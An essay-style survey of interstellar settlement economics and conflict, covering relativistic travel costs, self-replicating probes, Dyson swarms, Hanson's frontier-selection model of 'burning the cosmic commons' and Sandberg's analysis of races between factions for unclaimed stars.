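# Conflict among civilizations racing to settle and defend space

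## Distances, speeds and energies in interstellar settlement

Interstellar settlement means sending people or machines to other stars and using the resources there. Nobody has yet built a craft that could do this. A conflict over settlement needs at least two parties who could, so suppose that two factions each control AI that can design, build and run spacecraft, and that each can launch a probe to the same star. A faction is any state, company, group or AI system from Earth that acts as one competitor for space. The star is part of the cosmic commons, which is the stars and other resources in space that nobody yet owns or holds.

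Factions around a star could fight over its energy and the building material in its planets and asteroids. A faction with both can build launchers aimed at the next stars. They could also fight over political questions. *Space governance*, a research profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, raises the questions of how to allocate property beyond Earth and what instructions automated craft should follow once they have left. Whoever runs the expansion might fix the answers for billions of years.

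The offense-defense balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. If defending takes far fewer resources than attacking, the situation is defense-dominant. 80,000 Hours' *war in space* argues that violence is then not worthwhile and should be rare.

### Distance and delay

Nothing can travel faster than light, including ships and messages. According to an essay in the magazine Lightspeed, Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is about 4.2 light years away, and Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away.

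In an illustrative case, a probe flying to Proxima at nine tenths of light speed (0.9c) arrives 4.7 years after launch. Its report takes another 4.2 years to get home, so the faction that sent it learns the outcome after nine years. Any order sent in reply reaches a settlement that is already eight and a half years old. A round-trip message to Andromeda takes five million years.

Fast craft also give little warning, because they arrive soon after the light from their launch. An observer at Proxima would see this probe depart less than six months before it arrived. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) shows that the time between seeing an expansion begin and meeting it shrinks towards zero as the expansion's speed approaches that of light.

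### The reachable universe

The expansion of space is accelerating, so nothing sent today can ever reach the most distant galaxies. Ord puts the limit of what we can still affect at 16.5 billion light years. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those we can now observe. Craft slower than light can reach much less, because the radius shrinks in proportion to speed and the volume in proportion to the cube of speed. A civilisation that averages a tenth of light speed can reach only a thousandth of the matter it could reach at light speed. In about 150 billion years, even light will be unable to travel to another group of galaxies from the Local Group, which consists of our galaxy and the 54 others bound to it by gravity.

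The reachable volume of the universe shrinks too slowly to give factions much reason to hurry, so if they rush, it will be because of each other. Each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of that volume, and a million years loses 0.02%. Ord points out that a year's wait would make up for its loss if it made the craft faster, or the venture safer, by the same one part in five billion.

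All of these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains that a permanent edge of this kind exists only if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and the evidence on whether it will is unsettled. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported in June that the acceleration continues. In November, Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, described survey results that suggest otherwise and hint at a remote possibility of eventual collapse. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) covered a 20-year galaxy survey whose final results do not quite fit the leading theory. According to Ord's analysis, somewhat weaker acceleration would leave the limits roughly unchanged, but an end to acceleration would remove the limit on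 how many galaxies a civilisation can reach. This uncertainty does not affect conflicts over stars only a few light years away.

### What speed costs

At everyday speeds, doubling the speed of an object quadruples its energy. Near light speed the price rises far more steeply, and the Lorentz factor measures how steeply:

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

An object of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ, the Lorentz factor, is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 0.9c, for example, γ is about 2.29, so one kilogram carries roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules, equivalent to about 28 megatons of TNT. Increasing the speed by a tenth, from 0.9c to 0.99c, multiplies the energy by almost five.

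The launcher has to supply all of that energy, and the craft transfers some of it to anything it hits on the way. Dust therefore limits how fast a probe can safely fly, and a craft that never slows down is a weapon, a relativistic projectile.

A settler does have to slow down. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), a blog post, explains the difficulty in plain words. The home system can have a large fixed launcher, but the traveller cannot count on any equivalent at the far end. It must carry its own braking fuel, the launcher must accelerate that fuel too, and the fuel needed last is a burden on the fuel burned first. The rocket equation, in its relativistic form, gives the result:

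m₀/m₁ = exp[(c/w) · artanh(v/c)]

In this formula m₀ is the mass before braking, m₁ the mass that comes to rest, and w the effective speed of the exhaust. The mass ratio is exponential, so it becomes very large if the exhaust is slow or the ship is fast. Sandberg (2018) calculated in *Space races* that even a perfect rocket, with exhaust of pure light, must start braking with 3.7 times its final mass at a Lorentz factor of 2 and 19.9 times at a Lorentz factor of 10.

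Real fuels do much worse. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated the launch mass needed to bring 30 grams to a stop at the destination. The table lists these masses with the energy each kilogram carries, calculated for illustration from the formula above.

| Launch speed | Lorentz factor | Kinetic energy per kg | Launch mass, antimatter rocket | Launch mass, fusion rocket | Launch mass, fission rocket |
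|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1.15 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ J (3.3 megatons) | 0.079 kg | 20 kg | 31,100 kg |
| 0.8c | 1.67 | 6.0 × 10¹⁶ J (14 megatons) | 0.21 kg | 13,600 kg | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ kg |
| 0.99c | 7.09 | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J (131 megatons) | 3.2 kg | 1.3 × 10¹² kg | 2.9 × 10²⁷ kg |

The last entry is heavier than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg left out other ways of braking, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the destination galaxy's magnetic field. If one of those works, stopping would take much less fuel.

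### Machines that copy themselves

With such ratios, every gram of payload matters, so the obvious response is to send a tiny spacecraft that can build more equipment on arrival. A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, builds copies of itself from material at its destination. The same machinery could build factories, collectors or launchers, and in principle weapons.

The minimum size of a self-replicating probe is very uncertain. Armstrong and Sandberg take their upper bound, 500 tons, from a detailed 1980 design that needed 500 years to copy itself. Their working figure of 30 grams comes from biology. The smallest acorn weighs about a gram, and it is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large structure which makes more acorns. The analogy shows that physics allows compact replicators, but not that anyone can make one that works on a bare asteroid, without soil, air or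 water, after a journey of thousands or millions of years. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues more cautiously that large replicators are much closer to present human abilities, and that a population of them keeps spreading as long as its members copy themselves faster than they fail.

The payload problem also explains why the sources assume that AI will run the craft. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a ship full of couples with life support and an onboard factory would count as a self-replicating probe, but it would weigh thousands of tons and could not withstand hard acceleration. An AI and all its blueprints might fit into a few grams of dense storage. Ord adds that journeys between galaxies would be particularly difficult for biological humans, and 80,000 Hours expects them to stay behind, although probes might carry human minds in digital form.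 A craft that meets a rival at Proxima also cannot wait the more than eight years it would take to get advice from Earth, so it has to act on whatever judgment and goals its builders gave it.

### Power from a whole star

A 15-ton fusion probe at 0.8c has about 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, more than humanity now uses in two years at Ord's figure of 12 trillion watts. A faction might store enough energy for one such launch, but it would need another source for millions of them. The usual proposal is a Dyson swarm, a large set of solar collectors around a star that captures much of its output. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

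Separate collectors orbiting a star would avoid the stresses that rule out the single solid shell often pictured in popular accounts, but they could collide. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated that a full swarm at Earth's distance from a Sun-like star, with randomised orbits and no steering, would destroy itself within about a year, as fragments from each collision caused more collisions. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) suggests that stacking the collectors' orbital planes in parallel could in principle keep collisions to a minimum. Lacki would presumably reply that orderly orbits would not delay the destruction once enough randomness crept in. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) accepts that a swarm could be built within decades, but cites asteroid impacts as a further reason to doubt that anyone could maintain one for very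 long periods. A faction that takes a star must therefore expect to keep maintaining whatever it builds there.

Writers on the subject rank civilisations by power use on the Kardashev scale, named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev. In Ord's version, a Type I civilisation uses all the sunlight that falls on its planet (2 × 10¹⁷ watts), a Type II the output of its star (4 × 10²⁶) and a Type III the starlight of its galaxy (4 × 10³⁷). Kardashev's original 1964 scale measured the power of a civilisation's broadcasts, as Lacki points out, but the looser meaning is now in common use. Moving from Type I to Type II increases power roughly a billionfold, which is why a race to build the first swarm around the home star could matter so much.

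A star's mass may be a more valuable source of energy than its light. By Ord's figures, stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole releases 5.7% of its mass as energy. A civilisation that could exploit this would value a star mostly for its mass, and would lose little by arriving late because shining uses up so little of that mass.

### The 2013 feasibility study

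Armstrong and Sandberg were studying the Fermi paradox, not war. They wanted to sharpen the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations by showing how easily one could spread between galaxies. They used exploratory engineering, working out what known physics permits and what future engineers could plausibly reach. This method rests on two large assumptions: that humans can eventually do whatever nature does, including self-replication and intelligence, and that they can automate any task that anyone can perform.

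The plan begins with machines setting up one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They use the power to throw material into space and turn half of it into collectors that beam energy back for more mining. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power, a tenth of that power lifts material, and each batch takes five years to process and place. In an illustrative calculation using those figures, one square kilometre of collectors yields about 670 more in a single five-year cycle, so six cycles are enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation dismantles the planet in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

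In a forum discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a participant who rebuilt the model objected that it omits the cost of refining material and building infrastructure, and doubted that anyone would take Mercury apart. The complaint about refining is only partly fair, since nine tenths of the energy in the model goes to reprocessing and losses, but the factories do come free. As for Mercury, a swarm may not need it. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) puts the lightest possible full swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun at about 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms, less than a thousandth of the planet's mass. (The heaviest designs need as much as Jupiter.)

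Electromagnetic launchers, with an assumed efficiency of 50%, then fire probes directly at every galaxy within reach. They send two probes to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 0.99c, where a speck of dust can destroy an unshielded probe. Each probe that survives builds its own swarm on arrival and sends copies of itself to the surrounding stars, so two or three generations cover nearly everything. The budget assumes that the whole output of the Sun's swarm goes into the launch.

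| Braking method | Launch speed | Galaxies in reach | Total energy | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ J | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ J | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ J | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None (cosmic expansion slows the probe) | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 9.1 × 10²⁸ J | 24 minutes | 754 years |

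The six-hour launch in "Eternity in Six Hours" is the worst case for an acorn-sized replicator. With the 500-ton replicator, the same launch takes centuries or millennia, which is short on a cosmic scale but very long for a faction with a rival nearby. Armstrong and Sandberg regard dust and rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable parts of the design. Ten times as much large-grained dust would make it hard to travel beyond the Local Group.

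They also imagined humanity acting as one, with a shared desire to settle the universe. If factions divided the swarm, each would take longer to launch, because launch time is inversely proportional to the energy available. A faction that held 1% of the swarm would need 25 days to power the launch that the whole swarm could power in six hours (again an illustrative figure). If the small replicator is possible at all, the energy required would not prevent the weaker of two factions from launching.

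## Hanson's argument that competition burns the cosmic commons

If even weak factions can launch probes, many of them could compete for the same stars. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that if nobody can regulate this competition, the leading edge of settlement will eventually consist only of those who expand fastest, whatever the first settlers wanted. This process is called frontier selection. Settlers at the edge then burn the commons, meaning they spend resources on faster expansion until little remains for any other use.

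Like Armstrong and Sandberg, Hanson was writing about the Fermi paradox. Astronomers had already used selection to reach the opposite conclusion from Hanson's. Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that the distances between stars would eliminate every civilisation that kept pursuing material growth, and that stable, ethical ones would fill the galaxy. Carl Sagan and William Newman expected aggressive societies to destroy themselves with their own weapons before they could spread. Hanson thought these theories rested on intuition, so he built an economic model that allowed colonists to behave in many different ways and used it to study which would reach new stars first.

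Hanson (1999) reported in a mailing-list post, *Burning Cosmic Commons*, that the journal Icarus had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper. He was still citing it as a working paper in 2008.

### How the model works

Hanson treats space as a desert with scattered oases, which could be stars or any other concentration of useful resources. Colonists cross the desert by sending seeds. A self-replicating probe would be one kind of seed. The process repeats in four steps:

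1. A seed lands at an unoccupied oasis and grows into a colony.
2. The colony stays for s years and accumulates resources R, after paying the fixed cost of a launcher.
3. It spends those resources on new seeds, which cost C each.
4. The seeds fly x light years at speed v to other oases. Dust, cosmic rays and internal failures destroy most of them on the way, and only one in A survives.

The time from one landing to the next is T = s + x/v, the stay plus the flight. (Hanson counts the time needed to stop as part of the stay.) The expected number of seeds that each colony delivers to the next generation is

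G = R(T − x/v) / (C · A)

The term T − x/v is the stay, s. Dividing the resources by C gives the number of seeds launched, and dividing again by A gives the number that survive. Hanson calls G generational growth. If G is 3, each colony founds three more as long as there are unoccupied oases to land on.

Colonists choose how long to stay, how far and fast to send their seeds, and how hard to make them. Hardness is a seed's ability to survive the trip. A harder seed takes more resources to make, so C rises while A falls.

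For simplicity, the model assumes that all oases are alike and evenly spread, though Hanson later relaxes the assumption that they are alike. It also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that everyone has the same technology. Seeds fly much further than the distance between neighbouring oases, so the exact positions of the stars do not matter.

### Why only one seed survives

A lineage, meaning a colony and its descendants, advances at an average speed of x/T. Hanson's condition for the leading edge is that colonists there choose the stay, distance, speed and hardness that

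maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

G must be at least 1 because a lineage with a lower G shrinks with every generation and dies out. Within that limit, selection pushes speed to its maximum. Suppose the colonists at the front had a G of 3. Some of them could leave their oases a little earlier, with fewer seeds, or aim for stars a little further away and lose more seeds in flight. Their G would fall towards 1, but they would still replace themselves, and they would pull ahead of everyone else. This can continue until G is exactly 1, when any lineage that gained more speed this way would die out.

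At that point each colony launches just enough seeds for one, on average, to survive and found a new colony, whether that takes ten seeds or ten trillion. A frontier colony grows as fast as it can, and almost everything it has made is then lost in interstellar space. Hanson compares this with plants, which may scatter thousands of seeds and leave one successor.

Losses on this scale make hardness extremely valuable. Suppose that a seed runs the same risk of destruction in every light year of its flight. The number that must set out for one to arrive then grows exponentially with distance:

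A = e^(bx)

where b is the risk per light year. Making a seed twice as penetrating halves b, and halving an exponent takes the square root of the whole number. If a flight would require a trillion plain seeds, it requires only a million that are twice as hard, because a million is the square root of a trillion. Doubling the hardness again reduces the number to a thousand. A colony facing those odds would pay up to a million times as much for each seed to get the first doubling. The same trade-off applies to anything else that halves the risk, such as a better way of steering around dust.

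### A worked case

In this illustrative case, a colony's resources grow as e^(0.1s) over s years, doubling about every seven years, and one unit of resources produces one seed. Mortality is e^(0.1x) over x light years, so half the seeds die in every seven light years of flight. Each hop covers 50 light years at half the speed of light.

Only one seed in e⁵, or about 148, then survives a flight of 50 light years. The colony needs 148 units of resources to found one successor, and accumulating them takes 50 years. The flight takes another 100 years at 0.5c, so the front advances 50 light years every 150 years, a speed of 0.333c.

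Suppose a second lineage spends half of what each colony accumulates on something other than seeds, such as science or comfortable lives. Each colony must then accumulate 297 units to launch the same 148 seeds, which takes one more doubling, or about seven years. That lineage moves at about 0.319c and trails the front by roughly 1,500 light years after 100,000 years.

| Share of resources spent on other things | Stay at each oasis | Average speed | Distance behind the front after 100,000 years | Volume reached, compared with the front |
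|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 years | 0.333c | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 51 years | 0.331c | 230 light years | 98% |
| 50% | 57 years | 0.319c | 1,500 light years | 87% |
| 90% | 73 years | 0.289c | 4,400 light years | 65% |
| 99% | 96 years | 0.255c | 7,800 light years | 45% |

In Hanson's model, colonists who devote 99% of their resources to consumption rather than expansion still travel at three quarters of the speed of those who consume nothing. But they fall behind, because the delay recurs at every oasis and the faster lineage takes the best stars first. A slower lineage with a whole direction to itself would last longer, until faster neighbours spread sideways across its path.

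The penalty is much larger if consumption slows growth. The table assumes that colonists let their resources grow undisturbed and divide them only at the end. If steady consumption halved the growth rate, each colony would need 100 years to prepare, the lineage would move at 0.25c, and after 100,000 years it would be 8,300 light years behind.

The 50-light-year hop is also an assumption. With these growth and mortality rates, a flight twice as long needs a stay twice as long, so the fastest lineage moves at 0.333c whatever distance it chooses. Hanson's equations have a best distance only if growth at an oasis eventually slows, which makes very long stays less worthwhile. He concludes that where the risk per light year is constant, frontier colonists wait to launch until local growth has begun to slow. If the first settlers to leave the solar system did the same, they would wait until economic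 growth here had begun to slow.

*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) compares civilisations that expand at 0.5c and take 10 million years to fill the space they reach with rivals that expand at 0.52c and take 100 million years. The slower expanders fill more of the universe early on, but the faster ones eventually overtake them, so a 4% advantage in speed can outweigh taking ten times as long to fill the space they reach.

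*Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) describes simulations of civilisations spreading through a synthetic Milky Way, some as "parasites" and others as "mutualists". Mutualists did better when travel was slow, much as species that invest in a stable population do better on remote islands. Parasites won above a critical speed, which was close to the records that human spacecraft had already set. The paper still predicts that mutualism will dominate, because moving each ton at such speeds takes so much energy. That reasoning is much weaker for craft that weigh grams. At 0.5c, thousands of times the critical speed, parasites would win in the simulations.

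### What remains behind the front

Most of the settled volume will eventually lie far behind the front, so the argument's implications for that region matter most. Chance delays some seeds, and their descendants arrive to find the best oases occupied. According to Hanson's model, these colonists stay longer at each oasis, settle for poorer ones and put more effort into finding out which are free. If hardness is fixed, they also launch more seeds at lower speeds. On average, they keep falling further behind the front.

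Colonists who fall behind do not settle down, because they have inherited the preferences that kept their ancestors at the front. They still want to catch up, and they will not let a colony grow more slowly than a certain rate. They have no interest in resources that cannot support fast growth. If launching seeds has slowed growth at an oasis, anyone who stayed behind wants to leave as soon as possible.

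The result is a region with few inhabitants and large unused resources. Hanson compares the front to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Announcing the paper in March 1998, he predicted lone oases like ours in large, almost lifeless regions, along with many used-up oases and crashed seeds. He thought the Sun might be such an oasis and that a wave of settlement could already have passed it. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. Other writers had expected colonists to exhaust all material resources, which made the unused light puzzling. Hanson's model predicts unused light if building collectors around a whole star takes too long to be worthwhile.

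Burning the commons therefore means consuming only the resources that settlers can quickly turn into speed, and Hanson never estimated what fraction of the total those make up. The fraction could be tiny. In the worked case, a frontier colony stays for 50 years, while a Sun-like star shines for about 10 billion. Even if the colony captured all the star's light throughout its stay, it would use about one part in 200 million. The loss would be far greater if settlers could rapidly convert the star's mass into energy. Sandberg and others have since questioned how much a race would waste.

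Slower settlers might also use what the first wave left, a possibility Hanson considered the most serious gap in his analysis. He noted that a second wave from the same origin moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would reach less than half the volume, since volume depends on the cube of speed. By that measure, most of the lineages in the table would still reach much of the volume. The one that spends half its resources elsewhere would pass through 87% of the volume the front had reached. The resources quickest to use would be gone, but the starlight and most of the mass might still be there.

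In a 2008 book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson gave a less bleak picture of the interior than he had in 1998. He argued that a lineage could divert a tiny fraction of its resources at oases far behind the front and stay competitive for a long time. A few colonists left at each occupied oasis would soon develop it well, and if colonists stayed at only a few oases, they could later send out seeds and fill the rest. The regions behind the front would then be "lively and full". Selection works only weakly against leaving people behind, so Hanson thought the character of these societies might depend on rather arbitrary habits of the lineages that first passed through, which makes the interior much harder to predict than in the 1998 version.

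### What the argument needs

Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in stars that no one has reached. The computer engineer Wei Dai challenged this assumption shortly after the announcement. Hanson replied in a mailing-list message, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), that any effective property right would have to slow expansion. Some "sooners", a name for American settlers who occupied land before it was legally open, would then slip ahead, and the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. In the model, a pursuer who exceeds the fastest sustainable speed has a G below 1. Its numbers shrink with every hop, so it must start with exponentially more seeds to have any left at the end.

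Dai suggested that other colonists in the same area could enforce the rules, and could attack the descendants of violators wherever they met them. Hanson answered that they would have to treat every probe that could not prove its ancestry as an outlaw, and that outlaws who stayed ahead might not care. Dai then made a better objection, that large regions with a common ancestry could keep order internally, which would confine violations to their borders. Hanson conceded that this might make enforcement within a region easier, but said that each region would still fear falling behind its neighbours. When Dai asked whether the interiors might then remain relatively untouched, Hanson doubted that they would for very long and said that someone would have to work out a model. By 2008 he had adopted a version of Dai's idea, describing "threads" of cooperating colonists who keep outsiders away and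 avoid sending seeds to the same oasis. The more successful threads gradually take over more of the front. This cooperation reduces waste within a thread, but threads are still under pressure to move faster than each other.

The argument also depends on the first arrival keeping the oasis. If latecomers could easily take it, selection would favour strength as well as speed, and arriving second with a larger force might be the better strategy. In 1998 Hanson assumed that the first seed to land would hold its oasis. In 2008 he argued that even a moderately developed oasis could resist invasion with far fewer resources than the invaders would need, although long-range weapons might destroy what invaders could not capture. He also assumed that developing neighbouring oases together brings few economies of scale, whereas on Earth such economies have often helped people well behind the frontier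 compete successfully with frontier settlers.

Frontier selection can act only if colonists want different things or their values change as they spread. AI makes it less certain that either condition will hold. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* examines whether competition could produce an "evolutionary future" that almost nobody would have chosen, and uses Hanson's scenario as an example. Assadi points out that artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people, might preserve complex values indefinitely. Such systems need not age or die, error correction could protect their goals, and their owners could reset any copy whose goals changed.

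Faithful copying would let a single cautious civilisation stay cautious across a galaxy. But if several factions left Earth with different values, it would preserve those differences and make selection among them more effective, because each fast lineage would have equally fast descendants. Hanson lists stable personalities as one of three conditions for his analysis, along with enough variety among them and enough generations. He thinks even one or two colonists determined to win at any cost could be sufficient, given enough generations of competition. A pure expander, a settler that values only further expansion, would fit that description. So the values of the first few factions to leave may matter more than later mutations.

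Independence is easier to defend on physical grounds. In the worked example, an order from a capital 1,000 light years behind the front would take 1,500 years to reach the colonies there, because they keep moving away at a third of the speed of light. Ten generations would have passed by then. But colonies don't need orders from home if they all start with the same instructions and follow them. AI colonists could therefore be independent, in that nobody can control them, and still behave alike.

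Hanson's argument relies on many generations of settlement, which may be its weakest point when applied to advanced AI. Crossing 100,000 light years in 50-light-year hops takes 2,000 generations, so small differences can accumulate. Longer hops weaken the effect by reducing the number of generations. If each hop in the worked case covered 500 light years, the lineage that spends half its resources elsewhere would still lose seven years per hop, but after 100,000 years it would trail by about 150 light years instead of 1,500.

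Hanson's 2008 chapter explicitly assumes that no seed can travel a million light years quickly and reliably in a single voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan relies on such voyages and needs only two or three generations of probes. If it works, selection would have little time to reshape anyone's values. Factions could still race, since a probe that reaches a galaxy seven years late loses it if the first arrival can hold it. But they would be racing by choice rather than because of selection, so they could also choose to stop.

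### The early period

In his 2008 chapter, Hanson argues that the outcome depends on how well our descendants coordinate during a "crucial era", which starts when competitive interstellar settlement first becomes possible. While the economy around the Sun is still growing or innovating rapidly, those who remain there can send later, better expeditions to overrun anyone who leaves without permission. This threat weakens as growth and innovation slow. Once enough colonists with different aims are moving away fast enough, nobody behind them can influence what they do through rewards or threats.

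This timing is a problem for a central authority, given the 1998 result about when to leave. Colonists who want to stay at the front should launch once growth at home begins to slow, which is also when home starts to lose its power over them. Most racers would therefore leave at about the time the authority could no longer send anything better after them, so it could not count on them exhausting themselves with premature launches.

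Strong coordination before that point could prevent frontier selection. In Hanson's extreme case, a stable central government lasts a million years and ensures that all colonists have nearly the same personality, and each colonist prevents any deviation in neighbours, descendants and their own future self. If those colonists wanted to expand slowly, they would. Hanson did not present the uncoordinated outcome as likely, but he gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

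Some critics think foresight is enough to avoid the problem. *Against the Empire* (2008) calls Hanson's scenario almost a reductio ad absurdum of expansionism, since humanity has noticed the danger so early in its development and has every reason to avoid it. It adds that interstellar expansion will never be cheap, and that the costs of past colonial empires seem to have exceeded the benefits. These are good reasons for a unified civilisation to hold back, but they have less force where power is divided, because a faction that foresees the waste and stays at home does not stop its rivals from leaving.

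*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), a later paper that Hanson co-wrote, makes a similar point about civilisations in general. Where new territory supports reproduction, repeated expansion selects for behaviour that promotes further expansion, and individual motives matter little. Without wide coordination, something that stops expansion in one place rarely stops it everywhere. The paper also allows that any one civilisation may have only a tiny chance of expanding this way.

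## Who wins a race to unclaimed stars and what the race costs

If a probe can reach a distant galaxy in a single voyage, selection acts over few generations, so the outcome depends mostly on what the first factions own and decide. Sandberg studied that kind of race in 2018, asking how fast a civilisation with mature technology could settle the universe, what would limit its speed, and what would happen if parts of that civilisation competed with each other.

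*The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty of interstellar flight to the wish to arrive within a human lifetime. Machines don't need to arrive that soon unless a rival might get there first.

### Turning mass into speed

Sandberg considers a faction that owns a total mass R and can convert matter entirely into energy. It makes a share f of that mass into probes, each of mass m, and uses the rest to launch them. It therefore has N = fR/m probes. At a Lorentz factor of γ, the fleet needs

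N(γ − 1)mc² = (γ − 1)fRc²

and the energy available is

(1 − f)Rc²

Setting the two equal gives γ − 1 = (1 − f)/f, which simplifies to

γ = 1/f

and, since v = c√(1 − 1/γ²),

v = c√(1 − f²)

The table gives some illustrative values.

| Share made into probes (f) | Lorentz factor | Speed | Time to cross 1,000 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11 | 0.436c | 2,294 years |
| 50% | 2 | 0.866c | 1,155 years |
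| 10% | 10 | 0.995c | 1,005 years |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99995c | 1,000 years |

Going from the third row to the fourth shrinks a faction's fleet by nine tenths and saves five years in a thousand. R cancels out, so a faction that owns a moon can reach the same speed as one that owns a star. The richer faction can send more probes at that speed, or send the same number faster.

Three physical limits apply before the energy runs out. The first is the fuel needed for braking, and dust sets the second. Sandberg assumes that a probe breaks up if the energy of a collision exceeds the energy that binds its material together, which is about 66 million joules per kilogram for diamond. The highest safe Lorentz factor is then

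γ = 1 + km/(m_dust c²)

where k is the binding energy per kilogram and m_dust the mass of the grain. He takes a grain of 2.5 micrograms as a plausible hazard. By this formula (the worked figures are illustrative), such a grain limits a 30-gram probe to 0.13c, a one-kilogram probe to 0.63c and a ten-kilogram probe to 0.97c. The rule is pessimistic, since a real impact would damage a cone of material and shielding might absorb some of it. Typical interstellar grains are also more than a million times lighter, and for those the limit hardly matters. Still, a faction that expects heavy grains has to build larger probes, and then it can afford fewer of them.

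The third limit is radiation. To a fast probe, the thin gas between the stars is a beam of high-energy protons. At a Lorentz factor of 2, the beam delivers 46,000 watts per square metre, more than 30 times as intense as sunlight at Earth. Sandberg calculates that at a Lorentz factor of 12, a one-metre cube would reach 1,800 kelvin, about the melting point of iron. A metre-long needle with a cross-section of one square centimetre could travel at a Lorentz factor of up to 96 before getting that hot.

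### Two factions, the same stars

If two factions launch from the same place at the same time and each knows what the other is planning, the richer one wins everything. According to Sandberg, it sends probes of the same mass to the same destinations as its rival and uses its extra resources to make them faster.

The poorer faction could give up most of its targets and send faster probes to the rest, but this fails if the richer faction finds out which targets it chose. A probe of mass m and Lorentz factor γ uses γm of a faction's resources, including the probe's own mass, so the resources needed rise in proportion to γ. For example, suppose the poorer faction has 2 units of resources, the richer one has 4, and one unit of probe mass is enough to cover every target. If both spread their resources evenly, their probes have Lorentz factors of 2 and 4, and the richer faction arrives first everywhere.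 If the poorer faction concentrates on a quarter of the targets, its probes can reach a Lorentz factor of 8 and win those. But if the richer faction knows which quarter, it can use slightly more than 2 units to win those targets too, and still have almost 2 units for the targets that nobody else is trying to reach.

Secrecy is very valuable to the weaker side because a rival who doesn't know its targets has to guess. Sandberg therefore expects both sides to randomise their choice of targets.

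The timing of discovery also matters, because a faction that learns of a launch after it has happened must soon send something faster to arrive first. For example, to overtake a probe travelling to Proxima at 0.9c, a probe travelling at 0.99c must leave within five months. If the destination is 1,000 light years away, the faster probe can leave up to a century later. If the first probe is already travelling at 0.99c, even a beam of light sent to Proxima more than 16 days later would arrive after it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more generally that a first mover could begin settling space before anyone else could intercept it. The richer faction's advantage is therefore least secure at the nearest stars, where it has almost no time to respond.

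The richer side's advantage also shrinks as both sides approach the limits set by dust and radiation, since extra energy can no longer make probes arrive earlier. The outcome then depends on which probes happen to survive the trip, and a faction can improve its odds only by sending more of them. Sandberg compares these probes to lottery tickets and puts the weaker faction's chance of winning at roughly the ratio of its resources to its rival's. Factions might then launch probes that will probably fail, because a small chance at a star is better than none. The richer side can claim the safe targets and leave its rival with the risky ones.

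Wealth would matter less if a civilisation could accelerate its probes without supplying the energy itself. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) investigates whether pulsars, the spinning remnants of dead stars, could do this for electrically charged probes. Even if they could, a faction would first have to get its probes to a pulsar.

### When waiting pays

A faction whose technology is still improving may do better by launching later. If a probe launched today travels at v₁ and one launched d years from now travels at v₂, the later probe arrives first over a distance L when

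L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

For example, a faction that expects to improve its probes from 0.5c to 0.6c could wait up to 66 years for the faster probes and still reach a star 200 light years away as soon as if it had launched immediately. For Proxima, it could wait only 17 months. Sandberg notes that over a billion light years, a speed gain of one part in a billion justifies a year's delay.

Competitors have less reason to panic in a long-distance race, because a rival that waits for better technology can overtake a craft launched too early. Sandberg suggests that rational competitors might all wait until their technology could improve no further. But then the richest would win, and the others can foresee this, so they have a reason to leave early and in secret. Their best targets would be nearby, where a head start of a few years is hard to make up. Leaving early can also help a faction claim very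 distant galaxies. With enough of a head start, it could settle galaxies that its rivals can no longer reach, even with faster craft, because of the expansion of space.

### Gathering nearby resources first

Sandberg describes a way for a poorer faction to win openly. In his example, two factions want to reach a destination 200 light years away. Group 1 owns 80% of the solar system's resources and uses them to go straight there at 0.83c, which takes 240 years. Group 2 owns the other 20%, enough to get there directly in 361 years at 0.55c. Instead, it first expands into the surrounding space at that lower speed, collecting 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources from every cubic light year. It then pools these resources for a single fast launch and arrives after 214 years.

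This works because the volume Group 2 controls grows with the cube of time. After t years it has

R₂(t) = (4π/3)ρv³t³

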